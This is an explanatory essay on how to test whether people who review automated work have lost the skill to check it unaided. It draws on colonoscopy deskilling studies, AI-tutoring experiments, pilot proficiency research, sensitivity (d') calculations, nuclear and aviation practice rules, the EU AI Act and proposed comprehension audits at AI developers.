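Some reviewers who cannot check a system's work today could have done so a few years ago. Bainbridge feared that operators who stand by while a computer runs the plant would lose their skills in this way. The obvious way to test for this loss is an *unaided test*, in which reviewers work with the system switched off, but a low score has at least four possible explanations. The person may never have learned the skill, may have lost it, or may still have it but have stopped trying. The cases may also have become harder while the person's skill stayed the same.

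The right remedy depends on why someone checks poorly. Practice restores a faded skill, but it does little for someone who never learned the basics and wastes the time of someone who only lacks motivation.

### Telling the four explanations apart

AI often takes the simple work and leaves people the harder cases, and it is easy to overlook how this can lower their accuracy. Suppose a claims assessor gets 95 percent of easy claims right and 70 percent of hard ones. If 80 claims in 100 are easy, the assessor is right 90 percent of the time. If a system then takes over 60 of the easy claims, the assessor is left with 20 easy and 20 hard ones and is right 82.5 percent of the time. A manager would see a drop of 7.5 points in the records, even though the assessor has lost no skill.

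| Explanation | Design that isolates it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The person never learned | A baseline test before adoption or, for trainees, a control group that learns without the system | The baseline score was already low, or the control group learns more |
| The skill has decayed | A baseline, repeated tests, and a control group that keeps working unaided | Only the system's users get worse, and they recover with practice |
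| The person has stopped trying | Payment for correct answers on a random half of the cases | The score rises as soon as correct answers pay |
| The cases are harder | Matched cases at every test | The score on matched cases stays the same |

People remember cases they have seen, so the tester needs two sets of cases of similar difficulty. Half of the reviewers should get set A first and the other half set B first, so that any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out.

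A study needs the control group even with a good baseline, because scores can change for reasons unrelated to the system. If scores fall from 60 to 45 percent among reviewers who use the system and from 60 to 55 percent among those who don't, the system accounts for only 10 of the 15 points. Repeated tests also show how fast people recover. Someone who once had a skill usually relearns it faster than a beginner learns it, and someone who had only stopped paying attention may recover within a few cases.

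### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after it was introduced.

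In the period of about three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the period of about three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had certainly learned the skill. The remaining explanations are that their skill decayed, that they made less effort, or that the two groups of patients differed.

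Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise the published objections to the study: its two groups of patients differed, it included only 19 doctors, it did not report withdrawal times, and its secondary outcomes did not fall significantly.

The most serious objection is that the two groups of patients may have differed. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 percent lower in the later group. However, they adjusted for age only by dividing patients at 60, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Poland had also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from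 their waiting lists. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The extra patients may have been different, and the doctors may have been more rushed.

The results from the days with AI also suggest that the patients had changed. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points. They suggest that such trials may exaggerate AI's benefit because exposure to AI has made the doctors worse on the days without it. But fewer adenomas among the later patients would produce the same figures. Data from a few similar centres without AI could have settled this, because a change in the season or waiting lists would have lowered their detection rates too.

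The secondary outcomes don't count strongly against the main result. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about 20 percent, which is nearly the same proportion as in the main result. This drop was not statistically significant because the count varies so much between patients. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. That is reassuring, but advanced adenomas are so rare that a study of this size could easily have missed a 20 percent drop.

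Withdrawal time is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. If it shortened as detection fell, the doctors were probably making less effort, but if it stayed the same, they were looking for as long and seeing less. Without withdrawal times, the study cannot separate a loss of skill from a drop in effort.

Even if the drop is real, lack of practice is unlikely to have caused it. The doctors still did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, about four-fifths as many as before. To rule out other causes of change over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills would hardly change in so short a time, but this is also a reason to doubt that their skills decayed. Their preferred explanation is that doctors who get used to the system become less motivated and less focused when working without it.

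In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may be reallocating their skills. A doctor who can count on AI to spot growths may focus less on that and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to remove. They argue that this is harmless only if doctors keep the abilities they need when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to the letters, Budzyń's team described its study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

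*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial that looked for the effect and did not find it. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

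| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the adjusted results are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, so a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The less experienced doctors had worked an average of 17 more months by the last phase, and no control group did the same work without AI, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. The measure also excludes the smallest polyps, which may be the first that an inattentive doctor misses.

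Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas theirs had stopped. They suggest that the harm may be temporary and disappear once AI is withdrawn. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. But 11 of the 13 doctors did at least 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, which might have been enough to regain a skill that had declined. Comparing the first 20 cases after withdrawal with the later ones would help to distinguish these explanations. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though here too the doctors had time to improve for other reasons.

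As of October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* had found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. That result has several other possible explanations, and a later trial found no deskilling, so it is too early to say that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy.

### Taking the assistant away

Experimenters can avoid most of the trouble with patients by randomly assigning people to use AI and then giving everyone the same unaided test. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, did this in three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that already had the solutions, so they could get each one just by typing "answer?". The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three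 more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with a test beforehand, and the third used reading comprehension instead of fractions.

| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

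The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. To remove people who could not do fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This rule removed 26 percent of the control group but only 3 percent of the AI group, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers used the earlier test to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

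Ten or fifteen minutes of help can't have destroyed anyone's knowledge of fractions, so reduced effort is a natural explanation. The people who had help skipped more problems than the control group did. If they had solved those extra problems as often as the control group solved the ones it tried, each gap between the groups would have shrunk by a little under half. Lack of effort could also explain the rest, since people can answer carelessly instead of skipping. But the control group had just spent the session practising, so it may have been better warmed up.

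Paying for correct answers would have helped to separate these explanations. Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on how many problems they solved, so participants lost no money by giving up. A second test the next day would have shown whether the effect lasts. The experiments show that people do worse immediately after losing an assistant when they have little reason to try, but they don't establish that people have lost an ability.

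How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of them said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65 percent of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. The groups had done similarly on the earlier test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

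Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned students different types of help. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chat assistant, a tutor that gave hints, or only their usual materials (the control group). Both AI groups scored higher than the control group in practice, the tutor group by 127 percent. In the exam, which everyone took without AI, students who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the control group.

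This looks like a failure to learn. The students were still learning the material, and those with the ordinary assistant may well have known more at the end than at the beginning, but less than if they had practised alone. Only a comparison with the control group reveals the shortfall.

Bastani and colleagues think the students used the assistant as a crutch, and many did ask for the answer. But The Hechinger Report notes that the ordinary assistant was right only about half the time and used a wrong method 42 percent of the time. The researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions. So the two assistants differed in accuracy as well as in how much of the solution they revealed, and some students may have done badly because they had learned a wrong method. Liu and colleagues' assistant had the correct solutions, so wrong answers can't explain their results.

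Research on calculators gives some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. But they say AI might be different, because a calculator does the arithmetic and leaves the reasoning to the student, while an AI model can do both.

A clean test of whether people learn a skill requires participants who don't already have it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half the programmers had an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, then took a quiz without AI. InfoQ (2026) reported that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly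 faster.

Among the participants who had the assistant, the seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent on the quiz. The four who repeatedly asked it to find or fix their errors averaged 24 percent and were the slowest of all. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, but the pattern resembles the one Liu and colleagues found.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping participants from using AI, which is a problem for any unaided test. In their first pilot, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only lowered this to about 25 percent, so the researchers moved to another platform where they could record screens. If a quarter of the control group gets the same help from AI as the treatment group, the measured effect of AI will be about a quarter too small.

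Workplace trainees seldom have a control group. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but show them using skills they already have, while controlled studies can measure learning but only on a small scale. One attempt to fill this gap is *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), which compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally. Those trained with AI did better in their later independent work, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily account for the result.

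### Airline pilots

Pilots have relied on automation for much longer than the people in these experiments. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

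The study had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it cannot show how good they used to be. Comparing skills within each pilot partly makes up for this, because a pilot who wasn't trying would probably have flown badly by hand as well. Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep the mental skills may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. If so, two pilots with equally little manual practice could have very different abilities.

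Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found more evidence of decay in hand flying itself. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach to landing by hand, using only basic instrument readings. Recent practice was a better predictor of their precision than total experience or time since flight school, as one would expect if the skill fades with disuse. If the weaker pilots had never learned properly, recent practice should have mattered less.

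The two studies may disagree less than they seem, because a pilot can fly well enough for an examiner to judge the skill intact and still stray further from the ideal path than a colleague who has practised more recently. It is also unclear how much of the problem is due to automation. Long-haul crews make only a few flights a month, so they would get little practice at landing even if they flew every approach by hand. Separating the effect of automation from that of infrequent flying would require comparing pilots who make the same number of landings but automate different shares of them.

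### What people say about their own skill

People often don't know whether they have lost a skill, so asking them is unreliable, though much easier than testing them. In a study described in Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they had kept a high level of skill, but their performance on every manoeuvre was below the standard for a US airline transport pilot's certificate. That standard is a rough baseline for pilots who once passed the certificate test, and a questionnaire would have missed their decline from it.

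In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. By the third survey, 96 percent used AI daily. The researchers report that people became less confident that they could prove an answer correct on harder problems, and conclude that the bottleneck has shifted from finding solutions to verifying them.

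The survey can't show that anyone's ability to verify declined, because its three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, some people left and others joined, and there was no control group. Its most striking result, a drop in accuracy from 95 to 48 percent, compares an easy problem with a hard one, not an earlier date with a later one.

The survey is more useful as evidence about self-assessment. On the hardest problem, 48 percent of the answers were right, but people's confidence in their answers was about 35 points higher. Their confidence that they could prove their answers right was also too high, by about 21 points. A fall in this confidence could be an improvement if people were learning how often they had been wrong.

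### Does doing the task predict catching errors?

Most of these studies measured whether people could do a task alone. An organisation that uses people as reviewers needs to know whether they can catch the system's errors, and a person can have one ability without the other. The students in the life-support simulation could still diagnose faults after working with the aid, yet many had just accepted its wrong diagnosis. Someone who has forgotten how to find an eigenvector can still check one by multiplying it by the matrix.

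How closely skill at a task is linked to skill at checking it depends on how the reviewer checks. Suppose a reviewer answers yes-or-no questions without looking at the system's answers, then objects whenever their answer differs from the system's. A reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time will catch 80 percent of the system's errors and wrongly reject 20 percent of its correct answers. If their accuracy falls to 65 percent, they will catch 65 percent of the errors and wrongly reject 35 percent of the correct answers, and *d'* will fall from about 1.7 to 0.8. An unaided test of the task therefore also measures this reviewer's ability to check. It is a much poorer measure for a lawyer who checks a brief by looking up the citations.

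When a question has more than two possible answers, a reviewer who has lost skill can still notice most of the system's errors, because their own wrong answers will usually differ from the system's. But they will also object to more of its correct answers. A test that counts only the errors caught could therefore miss a serious loss of skill.

Shen and Tamkin came closest to measuring error detection directly. Their quiz included debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose faults in code, a skill they need to notice mistakes in AI-written code. The gap between the groups was largest on these questions and smallest on those about reading code. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. This breakdown was exploratory, and the faults were in quiz questions, not in the work of an assistant that people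 had come to trust. It also doesn't show whether experienced programmers lose the skill, only that people failed to acquire it.

Casner and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for experienced pilots. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, the skills that had weakened included diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. An examiner who tested only hand flying would have passed many of these pilots without discovering that they had trouble recognising what had gone wrong. *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance*, a paper on detecting cockpit malfunctions, gives the example of Air France flight 447. Discrepancies in the airspeed instruments disconnected some of the autopilot systems, and the crew failed to recognise that the aircraft had stalled.

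Colonoscopy lies somewhere in between. A doctor who misses more adenomas without AI will probably also miss more of those that the AI overlooks. But detection without AI doesn't directly measure how well a doctor finds the adenomas that AI overlooks, which may be unusual ones, or how well the doctor dismisses the harmless spots that it marks.

Skill at the task seems to help people catch errors. In the experiment with hidden defects in AI-written code, advanced programmers fixed far more of the defects than beginners did. But this compares different people, so it doesn't show how much one person's catch rate would fall if their programming got worse. None of these studies planted errors in a system's output and tested the same reviewers before they adopted the system and again after months of use.

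An organisation that is about to introduce a system could run such a study by delaying it for a random half of its reviewers. Just before the system is introduced and again six months later, everyone would do some cases alone and review others containing seeded errors. Correct answers would earn a bonus on half the cases of each kind. With 30 reviewers in each group and 40 seeded errors per test, an individual's catch rate might change by 15 points or so between tests for reasons unrelated to the system, much of it chance. The estimated effect of the system would then have a margin of error of about 8 points. The study could detect a loss of 10 or 15 points, but detecting a loss of 5 would require several times as many people. The organisation has to start before everyone has the system, because afterwards it cannot get a baseline or an unexposed control group.

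## Setting a required level of unaided checking and retesting it

A retest might show that reviewers now catch 10 percent fewer errors than before, but not whether they still catch enough. That depends on what the organisation would need from them if its system failed. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes a way to work this out.

Their example is an organisation that maintains a software service. Staff review changes to the software with help from an automated analysis tool, the checker. If the checker goes down, or the software changes so much that the checker no longer covers part of it, the policy is for experienced staff to review changes without it. The procedure is meant to test whether they could do this.

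### Turning a target into a required score

The organisation first specifies the class of error that reviewers must catch, such as missing password checks, how long they have, and what information they would still have without the checker. It then sets the minimum share of these errors that reviewers must catch unaided and the maximum share of correct changes they may wrongly reject.

Together, the two figures give the sensitivity that reviewers need:

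required *d'* = *z*(detection target) − *z*(false-alarm limit)

To catch 90 percent of errors while rejecting 5 percent of correct changes, reviewers need a *d'* of 1.28 + 1.65, or 2.93. A team that catches 50 percent of errors at the same false-alarm rate has a *d'* of 1.65.

The organisation can lower the requirement by tolerating more false alarms while the checker is down. If it accepts having 20 percent of correct changes held up, which may be bearable for a few days, the required *d'* falls to 2.12, and the team with 1.65 would catch 79 percent of errors instead of 50. If the organisation can safely hold back every change until the checker returns, it doesn't need any unaided checking skill.

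### Testing the reviewers and the checker

Testers then give the reviewers new cases with known answers, some with the checker and some without, and plant errors of the named class if natural ones are too rare. The unaided cases should resemble those the reviewers would face if the checker failed. If it is likely to fail because the software has changed, they will be reviewing unfamiliar code, and a test on familiar code would overstate how well they would do.

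The testers also run the checker alone on the same cases, which shows how much it could contribute. If the reviewers and the checker supply independent evidence, and the reviewers combine the two perfectly, the squares of their separate *d'* scores add up to the square of their combined score. In one of Gan and Gan's illustrations, the team scores 1.65 alone and the checker scores 2.5. The squares, 2.71 and 6.25, add up to 8.96. The square root of that is 2.99, so the team should score 2.99 with the checker and catch 91 percent of errors.

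If the real team scores only 2.5 with the checker, it is doing no better than the checker alone, perhaps because reviewers defer to the checker or miss the same errors. If the checker gives only a pass or a fail instead of a graded score, the lost detail will account for some of the shortfall. Repeating the test of the checker on current work also exposes silent failures, in which the checker seems to run normally but has become worse at finding errors.

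The table shows how to read the reviewers' two scores. "Good" means that the score reaches the required *d'*.

| With the checker | Without the checker | What this implies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The reviewers could take over today for this class of error | How long the ability will last, and whether they check as carefully in ordinary work |
| Good | Poor | The work depends on the checker | Whether the reviewers lost the skill, never had it or did not try |
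| Poor | Good | The reviewers have the skill but do not use it when they work with the checker | Whether they defer to the checker, or whether it distracts or rushes them |
| Poor | Poor | The target is out of reach with or without the checker | Whether the cause is lack of skill, lack of effort, a weak checker or an unfair test |

With a requirement of 2.93, the team in the illustration has a good aided score and a poor unaided one, so the policy of falling back on experienced staff would miss its target. The scores don't show that the team's members accept the checker's verdicts blindly, because depending on a checker with an excellent record can be sound. Training would help if the reviewers lack the skill, but the organisation could also buy a second checker or plan to delay changes.

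An automated checker can make good reviewers worse if they defer to it. Reviewers who score 3.0 alone will score 2.0 if they always adopt the verdict of a checker that scores 2.0. An aided score close to the checker's therefore suggests deference, while one below both the checker's score and the reviewers' unaided score suggests some other problem, such as a confusing display.

People who score well on both tests may still miss an error that follows a run of correct answers. Many of the life-support students accepted a wrong diagnosis after a series of correct ones, and a test with frequent errors does not recreate those conditions.

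Because of sampling error, a score close to the requirement is weak evidence of whether a team meets it. With 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, a measured *d'* of 2.93 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 77 to 97 percent. If a team only just reaches the requirement, there is roughly an even chance that its true ability is below it.

### How much ability to hold in reserve

Reviewers who meet the requirement on the day the checker fails may not meet it a few months later, and new training takes time to help. Gan and Gan calculate how much ability a team needs at the start to keep meeting the requirement until the training helps. They measure ability in units of *d'* squared, after subtracting what people without the specialist training would score.

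Suppose the team needs 1 unit of ability, loses 10 percent of what it has each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the checker fails. It must cover the period of the failure and the next three with the ability it already has. A team that starts with 1 unit falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 unit left after three losses, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372 units. In general, if a share *q* of the ability survives each period and training takes *L* periods to help, the team must start with the required amount divided by *q*^(*L* − 1).

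In the software example, untrained people have a *d'* of 0.5, or 0.25 when squared. Catching 90 percent of errors then takes 2.93² − 0.25, or about 8.3 units. Multiplying by 1.372 gives 11.4 units, which corresponds to a *d'* of 3.41 and a detection rate of about 96 percent. A team must therefore start at that rate to still catch 90 percent of errors three periods into a failure.

The team can start with less if the failure ends sooner, or if checking by hand during the failure keeps people in practice. Training already under way also reduces the amount needed at the start. In the first calculation, if trainees who will finish after one period add 0.2 units, the team can start with 1.15 units instead of 1.372.

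The loss of 10 percent per period is invented, and a real organisation would have to estimate its own rate. Gan and Gan suggest retesting reviewers at intervals and relating each score to the previous one and to the practice and training in between. But a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases measures *d'* squared with a standard error of about 0.8, and in their illustration a team that stopped practising would lose only 0.37 in a period. If each reviewer lost that much, the organisation would need to combine results from about 40 reviewers before the average loss reached twice the standard error of the combined estimate. It could also wait longer between tests so that the loss grows.

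Chance can also look like forgetting, because reviewers who did well on the first test partly through luck will tend to do worse on the second, even if they have lost no skill. Gan and Gan's remedy is to score the two halves of each test separately and use one half to correct for luck in the other.

The estimate depends on good records of practice. Job titles and hours of training don't show how often someone diagnosed a fault without help, or whether they later found out if they were right. An organisation can test whether practice prevents the loss by giving extra training to randomly chosen teams and comparing their later unaided scores with those of the other teams. People may learn different amounts from the same hours of training, so the organisation also has to test what they learned.

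### Why a better checker can leave a weaker team

Gan and Gan also model how an organisation would decide how much skill to maintain. In each period, it chooses how much routine work to keep for practice and how much training to buy, weighing the costs of both against the harm from missed errors. They simulated the same organisation with three checkers of different quality, and the table shows what happens when each one fails after working for a long time.

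| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

The team with the best checker ends up the least skilled, because extra skill makes so little difference while the checker works. Raising the team's ability from 1 unit to 2 increases detection from 59 to 68 percent with the weakest checker, but only from 99.4 to 99.6 percent with the best, which is hardly worth the effort. When the best checker fails, the team does little better than untrained people, who would catch 12.6 percent of errors.

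The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors, so carelessness does not explain this result. It is still better off with the best checker. Over a long run of working and failed periods, it misses 8.8 percent of errors with the best checker and 15 percent with the weakest. During failures alone, however, the best checker leaves it missing 41.3 percent, compared with 23 percent for the weakest.

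Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the organisation wants the lowest average cost or a minimum standard that holds at all times. In the simulation, requiring the team to be able to catch at least 50 percent of errors whenever the checker fails does not raise costs with the two weaker checkers, and raises them by about 15 percent with the best one. With a minimum standard, nobody has to estimate how often a rare failure will happen, and the standard matters more when other people bear some of the harm. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm lets its team's detection rate at the first failure drop to 23 percent, instead of 50.

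The figures depend on parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. Ability fades by 15 percent per period, and the checker is down a fifth of the time, in failures that last about eight periods on average. New training helps from the next period, which is why the team with the best checker recovers from 21.5 to 36.2 percent after one period. With the four-period delay in the earlier calculation, the team would get worse before improving. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed and that errors are no more common then, though a software update that disabled the checker might well introduce new errors too.

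The result depends mainly on the assumption that human skill and the checker can replace each other. If experts get more out of a good checker than novices do, a better checker could make expertise more valuable, and the organisation might maintain more of it. It can test this by measuring whether the checker adds more to *d'* squared for its stronger reviewers than for its weaker ones.

Gan and Gan acknowledge that the evidence from colonoscopy and aviation does not isolate their mechanism. The model gives a good reason to test the unaided skills of a team whose checker has just improved, but it can't predict how far those skills will fall.

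### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some industries already require people to keep in practice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*, an operator at a US nuclear power plant must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to duty.

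Seven quiet shifts may give an operator no chance to diagnose anything, so the rules also require tests. Operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each requalification programme, which can last up to two years. The standard programme in the Code of Federal Regulations includes yearly practice in handling emergencies such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. Every two years, operators also practise for a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can use a simulator for events that would be dangerous to stage. The regulator can approve a different programme if the plant designs it systematically around the job.

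The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires US airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days, in the type of aircraft they will fly or an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more with a check pilot supervising, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The rule sets no minimum for flying by hand between takeoff and landing, so it does little to protect the mental skills that Casner and colleagues found weakest.

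The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, urged them in January 2013 to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether its advice had worked. The FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90 percent of flight time.

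The auditors found a similar gap in how monitoring was assessed. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess whether a pilot was monitoring the aircraft, beyond listening for the pilot to call out actions and changes. A call-out is weak evidence of a check if the pilot can make it from habit. The auditors noted that assessors could instead measure whether pilots detect a changed autopilot setting or a deviation from the flight path, which is close to a seeded-error test.

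Fixed minimums are easy to enforce but may not match the amount of practice a particular job needs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a different approach in newer rules, which it affirmed on March 25, 2026, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program* requires a plant licensed under these rules to write its own plan for keeping operators proficient, which the Commission must approve. This lets the plant fit practice to its design, but the Commission has to judge whether the plan is sufficient. Operators must still take an examination at least every two years, and anyone who fails must stop work until they have retrained and passed.

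Gan and Gan suggest that organisations adopt three parts of the older nuclear rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would set the minimum by the detection rate it achieves, not by hours. If reviewers who check 20 documents a month by hand keep a *d'* above 2.93 and those who check 5 do not, the organisation has a reason to require closer to 20. The organisation would have to assign the amounts at random to be sure, because better reviewers may choose to check more by hand.

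### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight in a wider range of work but in less detail. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how these people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage if an automated component failed.

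Neither duty applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in July 2026. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, the date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

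Organisations that plan to introduce a high-risk system can measure their reviewers' unaided skill first. A training certificate may show that someone was competent when they took the course, but not that they can still catch errors after two years of working with the system.

### Asking people to explain what they approved

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes testing understanding instead of error detection at companies that develop the most advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. The audits are meant to check that the people responsible for this work still understand it.

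In a *comprehension audit*, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it, then question the people who directed and approved it in a meeting like the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. Participants can use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or compose answers. For each important part of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain its design, how the code behaves and why the team made its choices. They need only be familiar with the results, and nobody has to explain more about what happens inside an AI model than the field understands.

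The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. To discourage cramming, the auditors give little notice and grade what people understood when they approved the work, though it may be hard to distinguish this from what they learned the night before the audit.

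Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits a company would need to find at least one failure. If people would fail the audit on a quarter of pieces of work, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding a failure. If they would fail on only 5 percent, the company would need 90 random audits for the same chance, and 17 would find nothing 42 percent of the time. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. Auditors can improve their odds by choosing work that shows signs of inattention.

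One such sign is how much reviewers comment on code. In a study of public AI software projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026, changes made with AI received 36 percent as many comments from human reviewers per 1,000 lines as changes had in early 2024. Changes with no detected use of AI received 46 percent as many. Reviewers may have been paying less attention to each line because contributors were submitting far more code, but AI-written code may also need fewer comments. Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline as a reason to investigate, not as proof that people understand less.

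No company has yet tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues call the grading standards for them immature. An audit's open conversation can reveal misunderstandings that a seeded-error test would miss because nobody thought to plant an error for them. However, an audit doesn't measure detection or false-alarm rates, and people who can explain a design may still miss a mistake in the code. Auditors could measure both rates by giving the team several altered and unaltered copies of its own work and asking which contain an error.
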